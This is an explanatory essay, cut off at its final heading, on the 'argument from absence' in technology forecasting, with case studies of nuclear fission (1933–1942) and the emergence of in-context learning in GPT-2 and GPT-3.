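# How reliable is the argument that a capability is far off because nobody is working on it?

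## The argument and the assumptions it rests on

In technology forecasting, the argument from absence is the inference that a capability is far off because no research program aims at it. Forecasters often apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), where few people can estimate how many insights a future system still requires, but anyone can read the field's papers and job advertisements and notice what is missing. Like other arguments from silence, it relies on a failure to find something as evidence that the thing does not exist. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find the thing if it existed.

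In this argument, a research program means sustained, resourced work by several people whose stated aim is the capability in question. A lone enthusiast or a line in a company's mission statement does not count. A program is visible if an outsider could find it through papers, funding, hiring or announcements. The distinction matters because forecasters observe only that no program is visible, then reason as if none existed.

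Two further terms describe how a capability can arrive without anyone working on it. A by-product capability is one that appears in a system built or trained for another purpose. An example is in-context learning, in which a language model performs a new task from instructions or examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A precursor is an earlier result, method or dataset that the later capability depended on, and it may have looked unrelated at the time.

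People who make the argument often switch between three claims. "Nobody is trying" is about effort, and a single research program refutes it. "Nobody knows how" is about knowledge, and it can be true even when hundreds of people are trying. "Those who are trying make slow progress" is about speed, and it contradicts the first claim because it assumes that some people are trying. Each claim needs different evidence, so it helps to check which one a forecaster has supported.

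### Larson on abduction

Erik Larson, a computer scientist and entrepreneur who works on natural language processing, published one of the fullest versions of the argument in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). His version depends on abduction, the nineteenth-century philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's name for reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. Larson gave an example in an interview with FARSIGHT, *Is Artificial Intelligence a Myth?* Deduction concludes from rain that the streets are wet, while abduction guesses from wet streets that it may be raining. The guess may be wrong (a hydrant may have burst), and the reasoner revises it as more observations come in. *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, a review of the book in The New Atlantis, gives the example of Copernicus, who put the Sun at the center of the planetary system before much data favored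 that arrangement.

A reviewer for the Independent Institute reduced Larson's book to two premises and a conclusion. The premises are that a human-level mind must be able to reason abductively and that programmers have no idea how to give a computer that ability. The conclusion is that computers are not yet intelligent in the way people are. This concerns only the present, and the reviewer pointed out that Larson never gives a solid argument that programming abduction is impossible. Showing that computers won't become intelligent in this way soon would take further argument.

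In The Next Web's *Common sense is a huge blind spot for AI developers* (2021), Larson explained that deduction, induction and abduction are formally distinct, so no combination of the first two can produce the third. Older AI systems, built from hand-written rules, perform deduction, while machine learning, which generalizes from examples, performs induction. Scaling, which means improving a model by increasing its size, data and computation while keeping the method much the same, therefore yields only more induction. Hybrids of rules and learning fail for the same reason. Larson concluded that the field needs "a fundamental theory of abduction", which nobody has.

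That is a "nobody knows how" claim backed by a theoretical reason. But Larson also made the "nobody is trying" claim, telling the same interviewer that abduction "was largely forgotten" once the web made large datasets available. The reviewer in The New Atlantis made both claims too, describing abduction as "largely beyond the notice of researchers" and adding that "we simply do not know how to codify it".

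People had already tried to automate abduction. Larson mentioned abductive logic programming, which researchers pursued in the 1980s and 1990s and then abandoned, and the later use of Bayesian networks, which are graphs of probabilistic dependence. Larson dismissed the logic programs as reworked deduction and the networks as a variant of induction, "abduction in name only". This reclassifies failed attempts at abduction as attempts at something else, so the claim becomes that nobody is trying rather than that those who tried got nowhere. That may be fair in this case, but a forecaster who defines a capability strictly enough can nearly always report that no one is working on it.

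Larson was unusually specific about what computers could not do without the missing theory. In a November 2021 talk covered by Mind Matters (2021), his example was a speaker telling an audience that computers can do impressive things but "they" will be sorry if they bought one of this year's models. People see at once that "they" refers to the audience, but computers supposedly could not. In the FARSIGHT interview, given after the summer of 2022, Larson predicted that a language model would not grasp the difference between a person riding a horse and a horse riding a person.

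In *After AI*, a 2026 post, Larson conceded a "quantum jump" in language technology and acknowledged that Anthropic's AI had answered the hard language questions that the book posed as challenges. Larson still denies that such systems resemble human intelligence. *The Top 5 Misconceptions About AI Right Now* (Larson, 2026) lists the grounding problem, the question of how a word such as "cup" comes to refer to an actual cup, as unsolved.

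Nobody supplied the fundamental theory in the meantime. The language abilities came from pre-training, the first, general stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, and from a change of architecture that Larson now calls "a tweak". A defender of Larson could reply that whatever the models do is not abduction. That may be right about the mechanism, but it does not make the forecast correct. Larson had argued that language understanding was out of reach because it required abduction, and had given sentences to test this. Either the models do something close enough to abduction to handle those sentences, or the sentences never required it. Cox (2024), in *The myth of artificial intelligence*, a journal review of the book, repeated that nobody knows how to make a computer reason abductively, but judged it premature to dwell on the limits of data-driven AI. These positions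 are compatible, which is a good reason not to treat "nobody knows how" as a forecast.

### The AI100 panel on long-term goals

A second instance is more modest and probably more typical. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford University project, convenes a panel of experts every five years. The first panel, seventeen members led by the computer scientist Peter Stone, considered how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030. In *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016, p. 4), the panel wrote that nobody had developed machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent", and that such machines were not likely in the near future.

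The panel gave no reason for that sentence. The closest it came was two paragraphs earlier, where it described existing AI as "highly tailored to particular tasks" and said that each application typically takes years of specialized research and its own careful construction. In AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)* (2016), the panel added that none of the approaches it had considered suggested a general-purpose AI. Together, these remarks make an argument from absence. Capabilities take years of dedicated construction, and nobody is building machines with lasting goals of their own, so such machines are not near. The panel never spelled this out, and the reconstruction could be too generous or too harsh. But its other forecasts follow the same pattern. The panel expected self-driving cars and delivery drones, which companies and universities were visibly working on, to arrive, and it wrote that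 "autonomous transportation will soon be commonplace".

If that reading is right, the AI100 statement is a "nobody is trying" claim, whereas Larson's main claim is "nobody knows how". Neither rests chiefly on slow progress. (The panel also wrote that a race of superhuman robots was probably not even possible. That is a claim about what can exist, and a survey of research programs could not support it.)

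Google has since reported that a few dozen AI subagents built an operating system from a single prompt, for about $900 in fees. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues warn against concluding that AI can now build complex software cheaply, but such work does require a system to pursue one goal through many steps. Because a user supplied the goal, the panel's sentence about self-sustaining goals has held up better than its premise that every application needs years of its own research.

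### What has to be true for the inference to work

To get from "nobody is trying" to "X is far off", a forecaster needs three assumptions:

1. X arrives only through work aimed at X.
2. If X were near, people would already be working on it.
3. If people were working on it, an outsider would see them.

Some capabilities emerge as by-products of other work, which violates the assumption that a capability arrives only through work aimed at it. Larson argued for this assumption by claiming that abduction cannot come out of deduction and induction, so work on other things will never produce it by accident. The AI100 panel seems to have taken the assumption for granted, as most people who use the argument do. Even when the assumption holds, it doesn't imply when the capability will arrive. A capability that only a dedicated team can produce might still arrive within three years if the team forms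 next spring and needs two years.

The conclusion that a capability is far off depends on the assumption that people would already be working on it if it were near. That assumption holds only if people would notice that the capability is within reach and would have the means and incentive to pursue it.

The visibility assumption, that outsiders would know if anyone were working on the capability, is the easiest to check and to forget. Companies withhold results for commercial reasons and governments for military ones, as when physicists kept fission research out of the journals during the Second World War. Outsiders can also miss public work if the people doing it call it something else. For example, someone who searches for "abduction" will not find a group that describes its work as predicting the next word.

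The claim that "nobody knows how" rests on a different assumption, that someone must understand how to produce a capability before it can appear. This is nearly true of a bridge or a tax code but much less true of a trained neural network, because engineers specify a training procedure and discover afterwards what the network can do. The claim that "those who are trying make slow progress" assumes that the present pace will continue, but a change of method can change the pace suddenly.

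### Does effort follow opportunity?

The strongest support for the argument comes from economics. Valuable problems that look tractable attract money and talent, so if nobody is working on a valuable problem, the people best placed to judge have presumably concluded that it is not yet tractable. On this view, the absence of work reflects many private judgments, much as a low share price does.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, developed a version of this reasoning in the essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). The essay is about whether AI would transform the economy gradually or abruptly, but the reasoning also applies here. Before anyone builds a machine that does something extremely well, someone can usually build one that does it rather badly. If the task is valuable, even the bad version is worth having, so competitors enter and improve it step by step. By the time an excellent version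 is close, there should be an active market in mediocre ones. If a forecaster finds neither the market nor the mediocre machines, that is some evidence that an excellent version is not close.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a long-standing opponent of this picture, debated it with Christiano in a published exchange in 2021. Yudkowsky places much less trust in the foresight of investors and the wider research community. In his view, progress depends on what the few best-informed people know, and everyone else judges by average knowledge. The many private judgments that the absence of a program is supposed to summarize may therefore come mostly from people who could not have known. Yudkowsky has also argued that the thought "I don't see how to do this" feels much the same to an expert two years before a breakthrough as fifty years before.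 If so, "nobody knows how" is a poor guide to timing, because experts would say it in either case.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also interpret human evolution differently. Humans build rockets and chimpanzees do not, although the two lineages separated only a few million years ago. Yudkowsky sees this as a case of enormous abilities arising as a by-product, since natural selection never rewarded anyone for building rockets. Christiano answers that selection did not favor technological ability for most of that period, so its sudden rise once it began to matter is unsurprising. AI developers, he argues, aim for usefulness all the time, so they should obtain useful abilities early, in weak form.

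Christiano's reasoning is strong for capabilities that are valuable even in crude form, and weak for those that have little value below some threshold. A poor translation program still saves a traveler some trouble, so a market can grow around it. But a pile of uranium that almost sustains a chain reaction produces no useful power, so nobody pays for it. A forecaster can often tell in advance which kind of capability is involved.

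Researchers may also neglect a promising problem for commercial reasons. Larson complained to The Next Web that large technology companies draw researchers away from universities and toward products that exploit the companies' own data, leaving little incentive to explore anything else. The AI100 panel similarly noted in passing that funders had traditionally underinvested in AI research without commercial application. The complaint may well be accurate, but it weakens Larson's own argument. If commercial incentives explain why nobody works on abduction, nobody would be working on it whether it were five years away or fifty, so the neglect isn't evidence that it is far off. Larson has to rely instead on the claim that "nobody knows how" to build it.

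Researchers also draw conclusions from what others are working on, as forecasters do. A young scientist who sees no one working on a capability may conclude that it is hopeless and choose another subject, and the next scientist then sees the same empty field. If a thousand researchers avoid the problem, their choices may reflect only a handful of independent judgments.

### The argument as an update

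The philosopher of science Elliott Sober examined the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence in a 2009 paper, *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence*. Taken literally, the slogan conflicts with probability theory. If finding something would raise the probability of a hypothesis, then looking and not finding it must lower that probability at least slightly, by an amount that depends on the search. A missing fossil is weak evidence that a species never existed, because few animals fossilize and people find few of the fossils. Sober also discussed the physicist Arthur Eddington's example of a fishing net whose holes let small fish through. A catch without small fish is no evidence that the lake has none, since the net could not have held any. Similarly, a survey of published papers cannot detect programs that do not publish, so finding none is no evidence that they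 don't exist.

The same reasoning can be put in numbers. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% probability that X will arrive within five years; call that "near". Suppose also that the probability of finding no visible program is 0.4 if X is near and 0.8 if it is not. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false, is 0.4 / 0.8, or one half. Bayes' rule then gives

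(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.04 / 0.76 ≈ 5.3%.

So the absence of a program roughly halves the forecast. If the 0.4 becomes 0.05, the likelihood ratio falls to one sixteenth and the forecast to about 0.7%, low enough for most planners to ignore.

| Probability of no visible program if X is near | Likelihood ratio | Updated chance that X is near |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.4 | 1/2 | 5.3% |
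| 0.3 | 3/8 | 4.0% |
| 0.05 | 1/16 | 0.7% |

The 0.8 matters much less. It is below 1 because people do work openly on distant goals. At the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, researchers announced an effort to reproduce every feature of human intelligence. According to The New Atlantis, Herbert Simon, one of the participants, later promised that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. If the 0.4 is unchanged, replacing the 0.8 with 0.6 gives a result of 6.9%, and replacing it with 1 gives 4.3%. So people who disagree about the argument from absence mostly disagree about the number in the table's left-hand column.

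That number depends on how likely it is that people are already working on X if X is near, and how likely an outsider is to notice their work. The probability of finding no program is 1 minus the product of these two chances. If they are 75% and 80%, it is 1 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.4. For it to fall to 0.05, two equal chances would each have to be about 97.5%. That is a demanding standard, and a forecaster who treats the absence of a program as close to decisive is assuming it is met.

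Secrecy weakens the argument more than one might expect. Suppose that people work on 75% of near capabilities and 25% of distant ones, which at 80% visibility reproduces the 0.4 and the 0.8. If visibility falls to 30%, a search usually finds nothing whether the capability is near or distant, so finding nothing lowers the forecast only from 10% to 8.5%. By-products also weaken the argument. If three in ten near capabilities arrive as by-products, with nobody aiming at them, the number in the left-hand column cannot fall below 0.3 even with perfect visibility, and the forecast cannot fall below 4%.

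A forecaster who chose a starting figure of 10% after seeing little activity in the field has already counted that inactivity as evidence and should not count it again. A safer starting point is a base rate, which is how often something happens across a whole class of cases, estimated before considering the details of any one case.

The disputed number is a kind of base rate, the share of capabilities that arrived within five years for which an outsider could have found no program at the start of that period. Christiano's reasoning supports a value closer to 0.05, at least for capabilities whose crude versions sell, while Yudkowsky's supports one closer to 0.4 or above. Theory is unlikely to settle the disagreement.

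## Nuclear fission, 1933 to 1942

One way to estimate the disputed number is to take capabilities that did arrive and ask what an outsider could have seen a few years earlier. AI forecasters cite nuclear energy most often. Yudkowsky counts the physicists Ernest Rutherford and Enrico Fermi among experts who misjudged how near a breakthrough was. The historical record partly supports him, but differs in some details that matter here.

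When the nucleus of a heavy atom such as uranium absorbs a neutron (an uncharged particle found in most nuclei), it can split into two much lighter nuclei, a process called fission. Fission releases a great deal of energy and usually two or three neutrons. If, on average, at least one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the result is a self-sustaining chain reaction. A reactor holds that average at one. In a bomb it is higher, and if it were two, the number of splits would double at each step and pass a million after twenty steps.

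### Rutherford's remark and Szilard's idea

Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, addressed the British Association for the Advancement of Science in September 1933. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, quote him as saying that anyone who hoped to use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine. The summary in *Nature* left out that qualification and called such hopes "the merest moonshine". According to a 1939 biography, Rutherford made a stronger claim about making atomic energy commercially useful: "we are not likely ever to be able to do so".

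The qualified version was correct. Rutherford's laboratory had recently split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each hit released a lot of energy, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the machine used far more energy than the reactions released. The biography's version, a forecast about every future method, was wrong. Yudkowsky describes Rutherford as dismissing energy from fission, but nobody knew of fission in 1933.

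By then people had been talking about atomic energy for thirty years. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy called the earth a storehouse of explosives waiting for a detonator. In 1922 another British scientist, F. W. Aston, calculated that the hydrogen in a pint of water could drive an ocean liner across the Atlantic and back. The value of atomic energy was well known, but Badash and colleagues point out that scientists in the early decades were trying to learn how atoms and nuclei were built rather than pursuing it.

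Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just fled Germany, read about Rutherford's speech in a newspaper. By his own account in *Reminiscences* (1968), he was crossing a London street when he realized that an element that absorbed one neutron and gave off two could sustain a chain reaction, if enough of it were in one place. He did not know which element would do this. He applied for a patent on the principle in the spring of 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. It was not published until 1949.

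Other physicists showed little interest. One of them, P. M. S. Blackett, told Szilard that he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England and might do better in Russia. Szilard's first candidate, beryllium, looked unstable only because a published figure for the mass of helium was wrong. He then thought of testing all 92 elements in turn, but found the prospect boring and hoped to hire someone to do it. No physicist he spoke to was enthusiastic enough to help. The historian Spencer Weart wrote in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that Szilard alone concentrated on the problem for over five years. Weart also noted that the British physicists who thought Szilard's scheme unworkable were right about the mechanisms he was proposing at the time.

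Only Szilard was at work in those years, so a forecaster who concluded that there was no research program would have been correct. Even he eventually gave up, telling the Admiralty that he couldn't make the process work. His letter withdrawing the patent application is dated December 21, 1938, according to the papers filed with *America 1938 through November 1940*, a transcript of his taped recollections. The next day, a German journal received the paper that identified the right kind of reaction.

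### A search for heavier elements

That paper came out of work with a different aim. In 1934 Fermi's group in Rome began bombarding element after element with neutrons. Often a nucleus absorbed a neutron, and then one of its neutrons turned into a proton, which moved the atom one place up the periodic table. Uranium, number 92, was the heaviest known element, so the same process should have produced number 93, which nobody had seen.

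Irradiating uranium produced new kinds of radioactivity. In *Possible Production of Elements of Atomic Number Higher than 92*, Fermi (1934) used chemical separation to show that one of them, with a half-life of 13 minutes, did not come from uranium or from most of the elements just below it, down to lead. That left element 93 as a candidate. Fermi called one piece of the evidence not very strong and any definite account of the process premature, but other physicists accepted the new elements almost without dissent.

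Fermi had not checked for much lighter elements, because nobody had seen a neutron knock anything larger than an alpha particle (two protons and two neutrons) out of a nucleus. According to Pearson (2015), a physicist who reviewed the episode, the accepted theory also made an even split of uranium only 10<sup>−453</sup> times as probable as the ejection of an alpha particle. The chemistry was misleading too, because Fermi's group expected element 93 to resemble rhenium, as does technetium, a lighter element that was then undiscovered and is one of the fragments of split uranium.

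The group also came close to seeing fission directly. Emilio Segrè, a member, recalled in *The Discovery of Nuclear Fission* (1989) that they had covered a uranium sample with thin aluminum foil to block its natural radiation, and the foil also stopped the fission fragments. Segrè was not sure they would have understood the signal if they had seen it. He had heard that a group in Zurich saw the large pulses from the fragments and blamed the detector.

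Within months, the Berlin chemist Ida Noddack suggested the right answer. She objected in 1934 that Fermi had not ruled out all the known elements, and wrote that a heavy nucleus might break into several large pieces, but she never tested the idea. Segrè confirmed that the groups in Rome, Berlin and Paris all knew of her article. Historians disagree about why they ignored it. Pearson reports Segrè's suggestion that Noddack and her husband had lost credibility by wrongly claiming to have discovered element 43. Holden (1989) doubts this in *A Brief History of the Delayed Discovery of Nuclear Fission*, because the rival discovery that discredited the claim came only in 1937. Holden puts more weight on her idea's conflict with accepted physics.

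Szilard did not know about Noddack's article. He had a theory of chain reactions but no suitable element, while Noddack had suggested what uranium might be doing without connecting it to a chain reaction. Pearson thinks Szilard would surely have pursued the suggestion if he had heard of it. That is speculation, but it shows that a list of research programs would have revealed little about how close the two ideas were to being combined.

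The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann settled the matter in Berlin while trying to identify what they took to be radium in irradiated uranium. They used barium, which behaves much like radium, to carry the substance out of solution, then tried to separate the two by repeated crystallization. As a check, they mixed in some genuine radium. It became concentrated in some of the crystals, as expected, but their own substance stayed evenly spread through the barium. The substance was itself barium, which has 56 protons to uranium's 92. They reported this in *Concerning the Existence of Alkaline Earth Metals Resulting from Neutron Irradiation* (Hahn and Strassmann, 1939), but hesitated over a step that "goes against all previous experience in nuclear physics". Their former colleague Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch soon explained how a nucleus could split.

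The search for heavier elements led to the discovery of fission because aiming neutrons at uranium splits some of it, whatever the experimenter is looking for. Physicists had been splitting uranium this way for more than four years before anyone recognized the result.

### Fermi's ten percent

Yudkowsky has written that in 1939, three years before building the first reactor, Fermi expressed 90% confidence that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. The usual source is Szilard's recollection, taped about twenty years later. Early in 1939 Szilard asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, to persuade Fermi to keep quiet about chain reactions. Fermi replied "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask why, Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that uranium gave off neutrons when it split, making a chain reaction possible. Rabi asked what "remote" meant, and Fermi said ten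 percent. Rabi answered that this was hardly remote "if it means that we may die of it".

A 10% chance for is the same as a 90% chance against, but "impossible" suggests a verdict that events proved wrong, whereas Fermi was giving odds on a quantity that nobody had yet measured and that he was preparing to measure. About one in ten of the things a good forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen, so a single success does not show that the estimate was bad. By mid-March both his team and Szilard's had detected the neutrons, at roughly two per split, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. Fermi later recalled that slightly different numbers might have made it impossible. In fairness to Yudkowsky, Weart also describes Fermi as concluding at first that an explosive chain reaction would never happen.

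*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the website for the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, quotes Fermi more accurately. But it omits the five years between the London street and the conversation with Rabi and Fermi, including the discovery of fission. A skeptic in 1933 could reply that no known element would do what Szilard wanted, whereas in 1939 there was a good candidate and the open question was how many neutrons it released.

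Whichever wording is right, Fermi was working on the question himself, so his doubt was not an argument from absence. The same is true of another of Yudkowsky's examples. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, when the two were already building gliders and were two years from flying. These examples count against using "nobody knows how" and "those who are trying make slow progress" as guides to timing. The relevant evidence for "nobody is trying" is from the period before 1939.

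### The missing papers

For about a year and a half after the discovery of fission, anyone could follow the subject in journals and newspapers. Szilard tried to organize a voluntary ban on publication, but a French team led by Frédéric Joliot published anyway. According to Weart, the team's estimate of three to four neutrons per split, published in April 1939, prompted official research in Britain and Germany.

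Funding came slowly. Szilard first approached wealthy friends, who wanted to know how sure he was that it would work, and then borrowed $2,000 from a less wealthy one to rent the radium for his experiment. The US government promised $6,000 in October 1939. By Szilard's account, nobody in the United States ran any experiments on chain reactions between June 1939 and April 1940. The first reactor was then less than four years away, which counts against the assumption that people will already be working hard on anything that is near.

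Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission after war broke out. In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them, and within weeks the important results had disappeared from American journals too. Meanwhile the work expanded, and in December 1942 Fermi's team started the first self-sustaining reactor in Chicago.

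According to a short profile in Scientific Russia, Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, came across recent foreign journals in 1942 and saw that they no longer carried articles on nuclear topics. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a weapon and wrote to Stalin, urging the Soviet Union to build its own.

Flyorov had a baseline. Fission had recently been one of the busiest subjects in physics, and he had helped to discover a form of it himself, so he knew who ought to have been publishing. If the subject had simply turned out to be a dead end, a few disappointing results should have appeared in print. The war offered another explanation, since many physicists had moved to radar and other military work. Suppose, purely for illustration, that such a complete silence had a probability of 0.9 if a secret program existed and 0.3 if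 it did not. The likelihood ratio is then 3, and a forecaster who began at even odds should move to 75%. A forecaster who merely noted that nobody was publishing on fission would have moved the other way. (An AI company that abruptly stops publishing on a subject might leave a similar trace.)

Flyorov was right, but his letter was probably not decisive. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb geographies* that Soviet intelligence had learned of the British and American efforts soon after June 1941. According to an archive's summary of a letter by Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet project, scientists and spies both contributed to Stalin's decision to start a small program.

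### Where the inference broke down

The argument from absence failed for different reasons at different times.

| Period | Work aimed at a chain reaction | What an outsider could find |
|---|---|---|
| September 1933 to December 1938 | Szilard, mostly alone | Almost nothing |
| January 1939 to June 1940 | Small groups in several countries | Papers and news stories |
| After June 1940 | Growing government programs | A sudden silence |

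Before 1939, outsiders were right that nobody was working on the capability. The argument still failed because it assumed that only people aiming at a capability make progress toward it. Fission was discovered by accident during a search for new elements, though building a reactor took almost four more years of deliberate work. After June 1940, the argument's mistake was to assume that outsiders would be able to see any work under way.

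The argument's accuracy also depends on what "far off" means. If a forecaster had looked for a research program every New Year's Day from 1903 to 1939, found none, and predicted each time that no reactor would run within five years, 35 of the 37 forecasts would have been right. But the forecaster could have done just as well without looking, because the search found nothing every year. If "far off" means at least twenty years, the forecast would have been wrong every year from 1923 onward.

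This is only one episode, and people remember it because it ended with the atomic bomb. They tell few stories about capabilities that nobody was working on and that never arrived. The case is also unusual because the war brought money and secrecy, and in peacetime the first reactor might well have come later. On the other hand, Segrè and another member of Fermi's group thought that physicists could have discovered fission by 1935. The episode shows that a capability may be less than five years away with no program in sight. But forecasters need to know how often that happens, and they can't learn from one case whether it is one time in twenty or two times in five.

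## In-context learning in language models

Fermi's team built the first reactor during a war, and before 1939 only one person was aiming at a chain reaction. The developers of in-context learning worked in peacetime and published their results along the way, and several other research groups were already trying to build something like it. A forecaster who followed those groups closely would still have missed in-context learning, because it came from a different line of work.

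Given the text "hot → cold, tall → short, early →", a capable language model continues with "late". Given "hot → chaud, tall → grand, early →", the same model continues with "tôt", French for "early". Both prompts end with the same word and the model's weights are identical, so the difference comes entirely from the examples.

The usual alternative in the late 2010s was fine-tuning, or training a model further on one particular task. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, fine-tuning typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. It makes a lasting change to the model's weights, whereas a prompt leaves them unchanged and its effect doesn't carry over to other texts. Researchers call a prompt zero-shot if it contains only an instruction, one-shot if it adds one worked example, and few-shot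 if it adds several.

### The groups that were trying

By 2016, an active field called meta-learning, or learning to learn, had the stated aim of building a system that picks up a new task from a handful of examples. It would therefore have been false to say that nobody was working on this capability.

*Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (2016) introduced one of the best-known methods for learning from a few examples. A matching network receives a few labeled images and one unlabeled image. It computes how similar the unlabeled image is to each labeled one, converts the similarities into weights that add up to one, and uses them to combine the labels. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that the researchers randomly reassigned the labels to different classes of image after every training update. The network therefore could not memorize that label 3 meant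 "dog", and did well only if it used the examples it was given.

A second method, from *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017), goes by the acronym MAML. It looks for starting weights from which a model can learn a new task quickly. *Deep Compressed Sensing* (2019) restates it in two steps. First, a model with weights θ meets a task *i* and adjusts its weights to reduce its loss *L*, a measure of error:

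θ<sub>i</sub> = θ − α∇L<sub>i</sub>(θ)

Here ∇L is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and α sets the size of the adjustment. Second, MAML trains θ to minimize the average of L<sub>i</sub>(θ<sub>i</sub>) across tasks. Ordinary training would minimize L<sub>i</sub>(θ), the loss before the adjustment.

The difference appears even with a single weight and two tasks. Suppose the losses are 4θ², lowest at θ = 0, and (θ − 10)², lowest at θ = 10. Ordinary training on both settles at θ = 2, closer to the first task's best value because the first loss rises faster away from its minimum. But with α = 0.1, one adjustment covers 80% of the distance to the first task's best value and only 20% of the distance to the second's. MAML's starting point is therefore θ = 8, closer to the best value for the task that is slower to learn. Before any adjustment, the combined loss is higher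 at θ = 8 than at θ = 2 (260 against 80), but after one adjustment for each task it is lower (12.8 against 41.6).

Researchers had a reason to train the ability directly. A network trained to sort pictures into a thousand fixed classes is not trained to learn a new class quickly. The matching-networks paper concluded that a network learns from single examples far more easily when it is trained to do that. Two years later, *Memory Matching Networks for One-Shot Image Recognition* (Cai, Pan and colleagues, 2018) still followed the principle that "training and test conditions must match". Its method raised one-shot accuracy on miniImageNet, a standard image test, from 49.21% to 53.37%.

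In a related project, *The Natural Language Decathlon*, McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018) recast ten tasks, including translation, summarization and sentiment analysis, as questions about a passage of text. They trained one model on all ten, with no task-specific components. The model showed some ability to perform classification tasks it had not been trained on. But it learned from labeled data for each of the ten tasks, which in-context learning makes unnecessary.

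### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

The successful route began with pre-training on ordinary text. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which it had trained "simply to predict the next word" in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that GPT-2 could do rudimentary reading comprehension, translation, question answering and summarization without being trained for any of these tasks. Users could get a summary by adding "TL;DR:" to the end of an article, because a summary often follows those letters on the internet.

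A model can learn tasks by predicting text because text contains many small examples of them. A web page may list twenty French words with their English equivalents, and a model that infers the pattern will predict the twenty-first better than one that doesn't. OpenAI's GPT-2 paper cited the ten-task project and argued that a language model could in principle learn the same tasks from raw text.

In practice, GPT-2 was poor at these tasks. Brown and colleagues noted that it answered only 4% of the questions correctly in one test of factual knowledge, and was more than 35 points behind the best systems on a test of conversation about a passage. They wrote that the approach "clearly requires substantial improvement" before it could be practical.

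Earlier work had found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as the model grows. Brown and colleagues thought it "plausible" that in-context learning would also improve strongly with size, since it depends on skills stored in the weights. To test this, they trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (another word for weights), on 300 billion tokens (words and fragments of words) each. The largest was GPT-3. The architecture was nearly the same as GPT-2's, so the main change was scale.

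They then tested all eight on dozens of tasks with zero, one or several examples in the prompt, and never updated the weights. The results for TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and for the addition of two-digit numbers were as follows (percentage correct):

| Parameters | TriviaQA: zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Addition: zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
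| 125 million | 4.2 | 4.2 | 7.0 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.7 | 26.5 | 32.1 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 6.7 billion | 38.7 | 44.4 | 51.6 | 2.5 | 19.6 | 11.9 |
| 13 billion | 41.8 | 51.3 | 57.5 | 15.4 | 73.0 | 55.5 |
| 175 billion | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 |

The few-shot score on TriviaQA beat the previous best of 68.0%, set by a system that had been fine-tuned on the task and could also look up documents. On addition, the 13-billion-parameter model did better with one example than with many. GPT-3's accuracy fell to about 25% on four-digit sums. To check for memorization, Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 of their three-digit additions and found only 17. The model's mistakes also included failing to carry a one, as one would expect if it was calculating.

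GPT-3 still failed at some tasks. It scored 49.4%, no better than guessing, at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Fine-tuned systems also did better than GPT-3 on many tests.

The result surprised many people outside OpenAI. Some researchers had recently pointed to LAMBADA, a test in which a model supplies the last word of a passage, where doubling a model's size had gained only 1.5 points. They concluded that continuing to expand hardware and data "is not the path forward". Their argument was that people working on the problem were making slow progress, and it failed within months, when GPT-3 raised the LAMBADA record from 68.0% to 76.2% with no examples in the prompt and to 86.4% with several. Part of the gain came from the examples' fill-in-the-blank format, which indicated that the answer was a single word. With such examples, even a 2.7-billion-parameter model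 beat the previous record holder, which had 17 billion parameters.

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who had experimented with GPT-2 at length, found GPT-3 different in kind as well as degree because it could pick up many tasks from a prompt "despite GPT not being designed for meta-learning in any way". Gwern also observed that researchers believed such abilities required complicated architectures and algorithms, and that this belief drove much of their work. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern wrote that the gains had not tailed off with size, "to the surprise of most (including myself)".

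The training objective did not directly reward in-context learning, so in GPT-2 it was a by-product. But it was not an accident in GPT-3, because by 2020 Brown and colleagues were aiming at it and had chosen the model's size partly to test whether it would improve.

### What the model is doing

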